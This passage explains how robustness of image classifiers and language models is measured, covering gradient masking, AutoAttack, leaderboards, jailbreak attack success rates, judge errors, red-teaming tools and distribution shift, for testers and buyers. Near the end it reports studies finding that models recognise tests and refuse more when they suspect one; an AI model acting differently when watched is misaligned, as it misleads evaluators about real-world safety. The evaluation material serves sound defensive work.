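PGD fails when the gradient doesn't indicate how to change the input. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the classifier receives the scan. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. The measured robust accuracy rises sharply, but an attacker can still push pixels across a rounding threshold, and the classifier itself is as fragile as before.

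*REGroup* (2020) lists three forms of gradient masking: a defence may shrink the gradient to almost nothing, remove it, or add noise to it. Developers often mask gradients without meaning to.

Attackers can get around each form. If a step has no useful gradient, they run the real defence forwards but replace that step with a smooth function when they compute the gradient, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the rounding defence, the substitute can be the unrounded pixel. If a defence is random, attackers average the gradient over many random draws. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) used 500 draws, and reports that BPDA had reduced the robust accuracy of many earlier defences to 0%.

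An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes one against a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The attack combined BPDA with averaging and cut accuracy to 13–15%, depending on the reconstruction method. Without the reconstruction step, the classifier still had about 10% accuracy under attack, so most of the remaining robustness probably came from its training on damaged images.

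Gradient masking is still a problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews 2025 work on diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each input. The defence's apparent robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. In the same year, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings.

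Testers can look for signs that an attack experiment overestimates a model's robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests switching to a stronger attack, which should not lower accuracy much if the model is robust. It also suggests raising the ℓ∞ budget to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same flat grey, so accuracy should fall to 0%. If accuracy under PGD is still 40%, PGD is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that does better than a gradient-based one, since the gradient-based attack has more information.

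### AutoAttack

Each of these checks depends on the tester's skill and honesty, and developers usually test their own defences. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, which they describe in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020).

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes.
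- **Targeted APGD** pushes the image towards each of nine wrong labels in turn. It uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct label's score and a wrong label's score by another gap between scores.
- **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack, which also works on some models with masked gradients.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

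The DLR loss deals with one simple kind of gradient masking. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's scores by 100, its labels stay the same, but its probabilities move so close to 0 and 1 that the computer may round the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The DLR loss is a ratio of two gaps between scores, so it does not change when both gaps grow by the same factor.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another succeeds on images 31 to 80. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give 20%. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

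AutoAttack is slow. Wang and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on an H100 processor to run it on 1,000 images with one large model. Some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and its figures are about half a point higher than the official ones. Running AutoAttack also covers only one item on the checklist that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. According to the summary in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), testers should use diverse attacks, check that each has converged, and design adaptive attacks, which a fixed set like AutoAttack cannot include.

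### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy. Its main test uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For each model, the organisers list robust accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, the lowest robust accuracy any attack has produced.

These two columns put different models first. MeanSparse, an addition to already trained models, has the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, with 93.60% clean accuracy. APGD with BPDA reduces its robust accuracy to 73.10%, so first place goes to a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

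That model happens to be the one to which the MeanSparse developers attached their addition. The leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes, make it possible to compare several defences with the models they started from:

| Defence and test | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Original model, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (first model) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
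| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (second model) | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Each of these defences seemed to add between one and five points under AutoAttack, but scored below the original model under a better-suited attack. For the neural ODE, that attack involved computing adversarial images on the original model and then testing them on the defended one.

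*MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear gain in robustness even against an adaptive attack that the defence's developers designed to be stronger than ordinary PGD. An adaptive test by a defence's own developers is therefore weaker evidence than one by somebody who wants to break it.

Older entries did far worse. Four published defences have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, about the same as a model with no defence. The adversarially trained model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues presented in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so defences have improved since then.

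The CIFAR-10 leaderboard may not show the best current result, because its newest models as of April 2026 dated from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy for an unlisted model, which would rank first on both measures. But the robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone, the same test that overestimated MeanSparse's robustness.

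Perfect robust accuracy is probably out of reach on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that larger models and more data would raise it only to about 90%. In a small study, people's accuracy on attacked images also levelled off near 90%, because the attacks had changed some images so much that their original labels no longer fitted. A score of 73.71% is therefore about 16 percentage points below the likely maximum.

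It also lies far above anything verifiers have proved at this budget. The gap between attack results and proven results can be small, though. One older network on the leaderboard, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images, and papers about them seldom report how many more. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of models without adversarial training. The result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The table gives the average gap in percentage points:

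| Compared with | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (98 models) | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 (20) | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ (38) | ImageNet, ℓ∞ (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Best up to the same year | −11.92 | −7.70 | −29.40 | −17.76 |
| Median of the ten best | −11.79 | −7.50 | −27.19 | −16.73 |
| Median standard model | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
| Same or similar architecture | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |
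| Same architecture only | −7.92 | −4.04 | −13.96 | −8.52 |

The first row shows how much accuracy a buyer would give up by choosing a robust model over the best available one. It overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best standard models often have better architectures. The last row comes closest to isolating that effect. Bunzel found an exact match for all 30 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but for only 10 of the 38 on CIFAR-100.

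Even an exact match may favour the robust models, because many of the leading ones trained on tens of millions of extra synthetic images and the standard models may not have. Adversarial training could therefore reduce accuracy on clean images by more than the last row shows.

The averages also include many old models. Bunzel's ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 test trail the best standard model by an average of 5.85 points in accuracy. This gap still matters because the best standard model gets 0.5% of images wrong, while Bartoldson's model gets 6.32% wrong, more than twelve times as many.

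Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of all images, and a standard model gets every altered image wrong. If every error is equally costly, Bartoldson's model does better overall when

93.68(1 − q) + 73.71q > 99.5(1 − q),

which holds when q is above about 7%. Against the standard model on RobustBench, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, the threshold is only about 1.5%. In a high-risk use, errors are rarely equally costly. A hospital might accept extra false alarms to prevent a few deliberate attacks, though it would also want to know which patients the extra errors fall on.

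### Robustness as a curve

A leaderboard with a single budget leaves out what happens at other budgets. Scionis and colleagues instead plot robust accuracy against ε for each model. Two such curves can cross, as a small example shows. Suppose the smallest successful changes for four scans, in brightness steps, are:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
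| Model B | 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Better of the two | 5 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 8.25 |

Model A has a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 4 and 0% at ε = 8, while model B has 50% at both. Which model is more robust therefore depends on ε.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing an ε. The index compares each model with a "defence frontier", a hypothetical model that does as well on each image as the best model in the pool. It is the area under the model's curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve. Since the area under a curve equals the average smallest change, the index in this example is 5/8.25, or 61%, for model A and 7/8.25, or 85%, for model B.

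Real models behave in the same way. One CIFAR-10 classifier in their study has 58.9% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 70.3% for another. But its index is slightly higher, 60.4% against 59.5%, because it holds up better against larger changes. When they varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. Some of that movement may mean little, because most models have close to zero robust accuracy at very large budgets, so a few images can decide the order.

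The index can favor the wrong model for a particular buyer. A hospital that expects changes of at most 4 steps should buy model A, though model B has the much higher index. The index also depends on which other models are in the pool. The curve itself is more useful than the index to a buyer who knows roughly what an attacker can do.

The choice of norm can matter more than the budget. The model with the highest ℓ∞ index in the study has 66.7% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget but 7.8% at the usual ℓ1 budget, which lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. Talluri also describes a study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

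Curves take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues choose a mix of minimum-norm attacks to suit a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. With 12,000 queries, the attacks were at least as strong as AutoAttack at the usual ε in 28 of 39 comparisons on models that had not been used to choose the mix. On one ImageNet model under ℓ2, they reduced robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly better on average.

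The attack mix with the fewest queries is useful for rejecting weak models. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is below an existing model's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop, since more queries would only lower it further. But a good result after 4,000 queries is not enough to approve a model. All of the attacks in the mix use gradients, so gradient masking can make them fail too.

### Estimates without attacks

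Some methods try to estimate robustness without running an attack. The best known, CLEVER, samples many points near an input, computes the gradient of the margin at each, and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the margin's steepest slope in that region. The CLEVER score is the margin at the input divided by that slope.

CLEVER's calculation resembles the Lipschitz certificates of the previous section, but it estimates the slope from samples instead of using a proven limit. If the samples miss a steep region, the score is too high. Gradient masking makes this almost certain. With the rounding defence, nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated slope is zero and the score is infinite, although a small change to the input may still cause a misclassification. Ian Goodfellow raised this objection in 2018. A CLEVER score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness.

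CLEVER can still help to rank ordinary models. Wang and colleagues measured how often several methods ranked two models in the same order as an attack did. With ten images per test, CLEVER agreed with the attack on 81% of pairs of image classifiers. On models that answer questions about images, it agreed on 43% of pairs, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

Structural Gradient Alignment compares the edges in an image with the edges in a model's gradient, because the gradients of robust models tend to follow the image's visible edges. In its developers' tests, its results matched those of attacks for 84% of pairs of models overall and 73% of pairs of question-answering models. It ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds, compared with four minutes for CLEVER.

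Such methods are fast, which makes them suitable for deciding which models to attack first, but they should not replace the attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no general theory connects edge alignment to robustness. They also checked the scores against PGD and AutoAttack, so if those attacks miss a model's weaknesses, a wrong score could look right. In an audit, the vendor controls the model and could train it to score well.

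### Poisoning and privacy attacks

Robust accuracy only measures resistance to evasion. For backdoors, testers report the attack success rate and clean accuracy together. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, excluding inputs that truly have that label. Clean accuracy shows whether the model still works normally on inputs without the trigger. If a model labels 970 of 1,000 stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, while its clean accuracy drops only from 95.3% to 95.1%, the backdoor is both effective and hard to notice. Testers also need both numbers to evaluate a defence, because a model that labels everything a stop sign would have an attack success rate of zero but low clean accuracy.

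Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference attacks. Suppose a tester has 10,000 records from the training set and 10,000 others. One attack flags 6,000 of the first group and 4,000 of the second. It is right 60% of the time, but nobody could be confident about any single record it flags. Another attack flags 100 records from the training set and one record from outside it. Its overall accuracy is only about 50.5%, yet 100 of the 101 records it flags were in the training set.

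Testers therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the second attack has a true-positive rate of 1%, a hundred times the rate from guessing. It violates the privacy of those 100 people even though it looks useless on average.

### Tools

The choice of software can change a robustness figure as much as the choice of attack. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, tests implementations of attacks and has covered 102 so far. It runs each attack on the same nine networks, counts every query, and scores how close the attack's curve comes to the best result that all the attacks achieve together. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). A tester who used the ART version could have reported a fragile model as robust. Cinà and colleagues attribute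 such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crash under certain conditions.

| Tool | Main use | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, with defences | Releases continued into 2025 |
| Foolbox | Evasion attacks | Version 3.3.4 dates from 2024 |
| CleverHans | Reference versions of basic evasion attacks | Version 4.0.0 dates from 2021 |
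| AttackBench | Comparing implementations of attacks | Leaderboard accepts new attacks |
| Auto-ART | Screening for masking, attacks under several norms, compliance reports | New in 2026, from one developer |

ART, which began at IBM, is the natural starting point for a team that needs to test more than evasion, though the APGD result is a reason to check its attacks against another library. Foolbox is narrower and works well with the RobustBench software, which lets a tester load a published model by name and attack it. CleverHans is now mainly useful for teaching and reproducing older experiments.

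Auto-ART is the most ambitious of these tools and has the least evidence behind it. Talluri reports that it detects 92% of masked models, which is 11 of 12 test cases, and he chose a detection threshold to reach that rate on the same 12. One of its three warning signals is a large average gradient. A defence that makes gradients vanish would not trigger this signal, so both of the others would have to flag it. Talluri's table of reference results also gives a robust accuracy of 71.07% for a 2022 model that RobustBench lists at 63.35%.

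Auto-ART can also combine clean accuracy, attack success and certified accuracy into one "security score", with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under this formula, a ten-point gain in clean accuracy offsets a ten-point rise in attack success. A hospital would have to decide whether to accept that trade-off, and it can do so only if the tester reports the three numbers separately.

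## Attack experiments on language models

Measuring robust accuracy requires a correct answer for each input and a limit on how far an attacker may change that input. Both are usually missing when a language model writes free text. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the limit makes sense for images. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should answer "dog", so the attack has not caused an error. The limit keeps the altered picture close enough to the original that the original label still applies. But a developer who doesn't want a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon wants that to hold for every input, however far it is from some original request. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning in text, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence.

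Testers draw up a list of harmful requests, attack the model with each, and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. Testers can recognise a successful backdoor attack just by comparing two labels, but a judge (a person or a program) has to decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful.

The attack success rate (ASR) for a language model is weaker evidence than it appears. A weak attack makes it too low and a lenient judge makes it too high, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. For image classifiers, measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because anyone can check that the label is wrong when an attack succeeds.

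### What the rate depends on

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots for its patients, and the vendors report ASRs of 10% and 30%. Each figure depends on:

- the set of requests;
- the attacker's conditions, such as time, knowledge of the model, and whether the attacker could practise on the same requests that count towards the score;
- the system's settings, including the developer's standing instructions and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word;
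- the judge;
- the aggregation, which is the rule for turning many attempts at one request into a single success or failure.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that testers often compare ASRs that have no common meaning. They treat an ASR as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors care about the patients in a trial mainly because of what the results imply for other patients. In the same way, an ASR from 100 requests is useful only as an estimate of a population quantity:

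α = the probability that a request drawn from the population of interest leads to a truly harmful response, under stated conditions

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the population quantities they estimate are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its own quantity.

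### One attempt or many

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison by Huang and colleagues lacked coherence. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. They scored one response per request for the established method, but generated 392 per request for their own and scored the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures are little evidence of which method is better.

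If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attack attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The same model could therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% or 64%, depending on whether the rate is calculated per attempt or per set of 50 attempts.

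It isn't possible to convert one rate into the other without knowing how the chances vary between requests. The two models in this example have the same one-attempt rate:

| | Chance per attempt | ASR, one attempt | ASR, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% for every request | 2% | 64% |
| Model B | 100% for 2 requests in 100, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings, which control how a model picks its words. They collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it from almost zero to a small value for many others. The average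 therefore barely changed, but repeated attempts turned the small chances into successes. For a single attempt, these results partly contradict Huang and colleagues' conclusion that certain settings make models more vulnerable, because only the highest temperatures changed the ASR noticeably.

Repetition may also explain much of the apparent success of elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the best method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The unaltered requests had an ASR of 31%, but each was tried only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each unaltered request 50 times, the ASR was 83%. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% may come from the judge rather than the attack, but a new attack method should at least have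 to beat simple repetition.

The rate the hospital needs depends on its threat model. The one-attempt rate applies to a user who asks only once. If the hospital locks an account after five refusals, the best-of-five rate, about 10% for model A, is more relevant. A vendor could report the ASR for different numbers of attempts, as testers of image classifiers can plot robust accuracy against ε.

### Requests that are not harmful

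An ASR can also lack validity because the requests don't represent the harm in question. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. They reported that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibits such use. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high ASR on such a list may only show that a model answers legitimate questions.

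Comparing attack success rates (ASR) between categories is also problematic because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may have a higher ASR for fraud than for hate speech simply because the fraud requests were easier.

### Errors by the judge

Even if both vendors use the same requests, settings and number of attempts, the judge can bias the comparison. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. For single attempts, the expected ASR is

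TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. If the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second, the expected measured attack success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Using the same judge with equal accuracy on both systems is therefore not enough to make their measured rates comparable.

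False positives matter most for safe systems. If α is 1%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, the expected ASR is about 6%, and roughly 85% of the reported successes are false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse. If this judge's errors were independent, a chatbot that never gave a harmful response would have a best-of-50 ASR of 92%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. Human labellers confirmed only 1,437 of 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other automated judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated attempts had the highest attack success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Agreement between judges was little help in identifying correct verdicts, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the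 wrong answer.

These figures make automated judges look worse than they are overall, because the researchers labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged. This excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But an ASR counts flagged responses, so wrongly flagged ones inflate it. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

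Some disagreements between judges are about the meaning of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

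| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The attack success rate (ASR) also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

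The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are not a definitive record of which responses were harmful. But a second attack had a higher ASR than the first under all eight judges, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Large differences in ASR can therefore persist when the judge changes, but a difference of a few points may not.

### Correcting for judge error

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the expected ASR can be solved for α:

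α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the system with an ASR of 60%, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and provides a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the test and this sample. The correction works poorly when the judge is close to chance, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates become large errors in α.

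Because human labelling is expensive, a tester may estimate the error rates on one system and reuse them for others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make the weaker of two models look better, with high apparent confidence. In the example of the two equally safe systems, using the first system's error rates gives a corrected figure for the second of (0.60 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 73%, which widens the false gap between them from 14 points to 23. The hospital should therefore ask for human-labelled samples from both chatbots.

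### From the test to real use

Defences that look robust against a fixed list of attacks do worse against attackers who adapt to them (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, 2026). The same happened earlier with image classifiers.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, although recognising a test when asked is different from suspecting one unprompted. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused more often when they spontaneously voiced such a suspicion, so an attack success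 rate may make a model look safer than it is.

### Tools

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for testing language models. The tester supplies a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that runs the model on them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. Inspect reports overall scores and logs individual samples. These logs are valuable because, as Chouldechova and colleagues found, testers often cannot correct a flawed attack success rate (ASR) afterwards without very detailed records. The Institute also offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The latest listed release of Inspect, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), dates from 26 September and is still labelled a beta version.

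NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* needs less preparation. By default, it runs all its active probes against a model and scores the responses with the detectors recommended for each probe. NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor runs garak and includes a log of hits in its reports. rubinlake's guide *Garak* dates version 0.17.0 to September 2026 and advises against using garak's scores alone to decide whether to release a product. This is sensible because a clean scan shows only that the detectors recognised no problems in the model's responses to these probes.

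Microsoft's *PyRIT* supports automated attacks and testing by people. It scores whether an attack achieved its objective as true or false, and usually scores harm on a scale. Microsoft (2026) checks the judges that assign these scores against several hundred responses graded by people, which few testers do. But in attacks over several conversation turns, PyRIT stops as soon as the judge returns "true", so one false positive can count as a success. The AI Red Teaming Agent, a Microsoft service built on PyRIT, reports an attack success rate (ASR). rubinlake's *PyRIT* dates version 1.0.0 to July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to September.

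AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a benchmark with fixed rules. MLCommons reports a Resilience Gap, the share of acceptable responses without an attack minus the share under attack, and grades systems in five bands. A small gap can be misleading, because a chatbot that responds acceptably only 60% of the time in both conditions has a gap of zero. MLCommons uses identical judges in both conditions so that the figures are comparable, but this doesn't help if an attack changes the style of the responses in a way that alters the judges' error rates. None of the 39 systems tested in version 0.5 received a grade above "Good" under attack. MLCommons withheld their names, so buyers cannot use the results to choose between them. MLCommons (2026) has since introduced a revised method that starts from a taxonomy of attacks.

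*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards reliably, rather than by attack success rate. This measure can account for repeated attempts, since each one costs money, but a tester still needs a valid judge to recognise when an attack has worked.

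## Tests with damaged or unfamiliar data

The tumour classifier can fail without an attacker. A patient may move during the scan, a technician may compress the file too much, or the hospital may buy a new scanner. A system's users can also change. Turri and colleagues imagine a speech recogniser for an oldies music service that works well for six months, then loses accuracy as teenagers sign up. Testers measure robustness to such changes by damaging the test data in predefined ways or collecting new data, then calculating average performance rather than the worst case.

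### Damaged images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Because some kinds are harder to cope with than others, they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. The corruption error for one kind of damage is

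CE = (sum of the model's error rates at the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same levels)

Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The model's corruption error for fog is 215/350, or 61%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over all 15 kinds of corruption.

ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an mCE of 76.7%, meaning that it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images. On undamaged images it made 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9%, against 43.5%). Its better results on damaged images could therefore come entirely from being a better classifier in general. To check this, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged images before comparing it with AlexNet. By that measure, robustness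 had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

The mCE gives every kind of damage equal weight. Hospital scans can be blurred but are not affected by fog, so a hospital would learn more from testing a model on the kinds of damage its own equipment produces, weighted by how often they occur.

### Effective robustness

Undamaged images from a new source can also cause errors. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models, one with 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on new data, the other with 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

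Their measure, effective robustness, is accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new data, and β is a curve, fitted to many ordinary models, that gives the usual acc₂ for each acc₁. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test usually get 70% on the new data, and those with 90% usually get 80%, the first model has an effective robustness (ρ) of +5 points and the second has −4 points. A developer can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a defence changes the acc₂ of the model it is applied to.

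A study of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception to the poor results, but the gains on new photographs were only around 1 or 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

Models have improved a lot since then. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from images without labels. A simple classifier built on it scores 88.4% on ImageNet and 79.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken from varied angles, although the two tests cover different numbers of classes. Earlier classifiers had lost 40–45% on ObjectNet.

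Adversarial training, which helps against worst-case attacks, can make a model worse at handling natural distribution shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain why in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. If a classifier recognises cows only by their bodies, an attacker limited to a fixed ℓ2 perturbation can apply all of it to the body. If the classifier also relies on the grass, the attacker has to split the perturbation between the two, so adversarial training encourages the classifier to use the grass. The classifier then fails on a cow on a beach. In tests on five datasets, twenty adversarially trained models relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did.

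The effect depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, an attacker can change both the grass and the body without using up more of the perturbation limit, so relying on the grass helps the model only if the background signal is larger in scale. Using synthetic data, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce a model's reliance on such cues when the cues are only moderately correlated with the label. In real video, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points against small changes between frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without the defence. A buyer therefore needs separate tests for attacks and for natural shift.

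### New hospitals and new scanners

When a model is used at a new hospital, the patients, laboratory methods and equipment usually all change at once. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the scanner. They scanned each of 384 breast cancer slides on five devices. Each slide came from a different patient at one Stockholm hospital. They tested 14 image models that turn a slide into lists of numbers, 13 of them made for pathology. For each model, they trained small classifiers on a public collection from more than 40 other sites to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers.

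Their main accuracy measure was the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC stayed largely stable across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. The AUC does not measure such shifts because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner lowered every probability by 0.15, the order would stay the same, but a tumour that scored 0.60 would fall to 0.45, below a threshold of 0.5.

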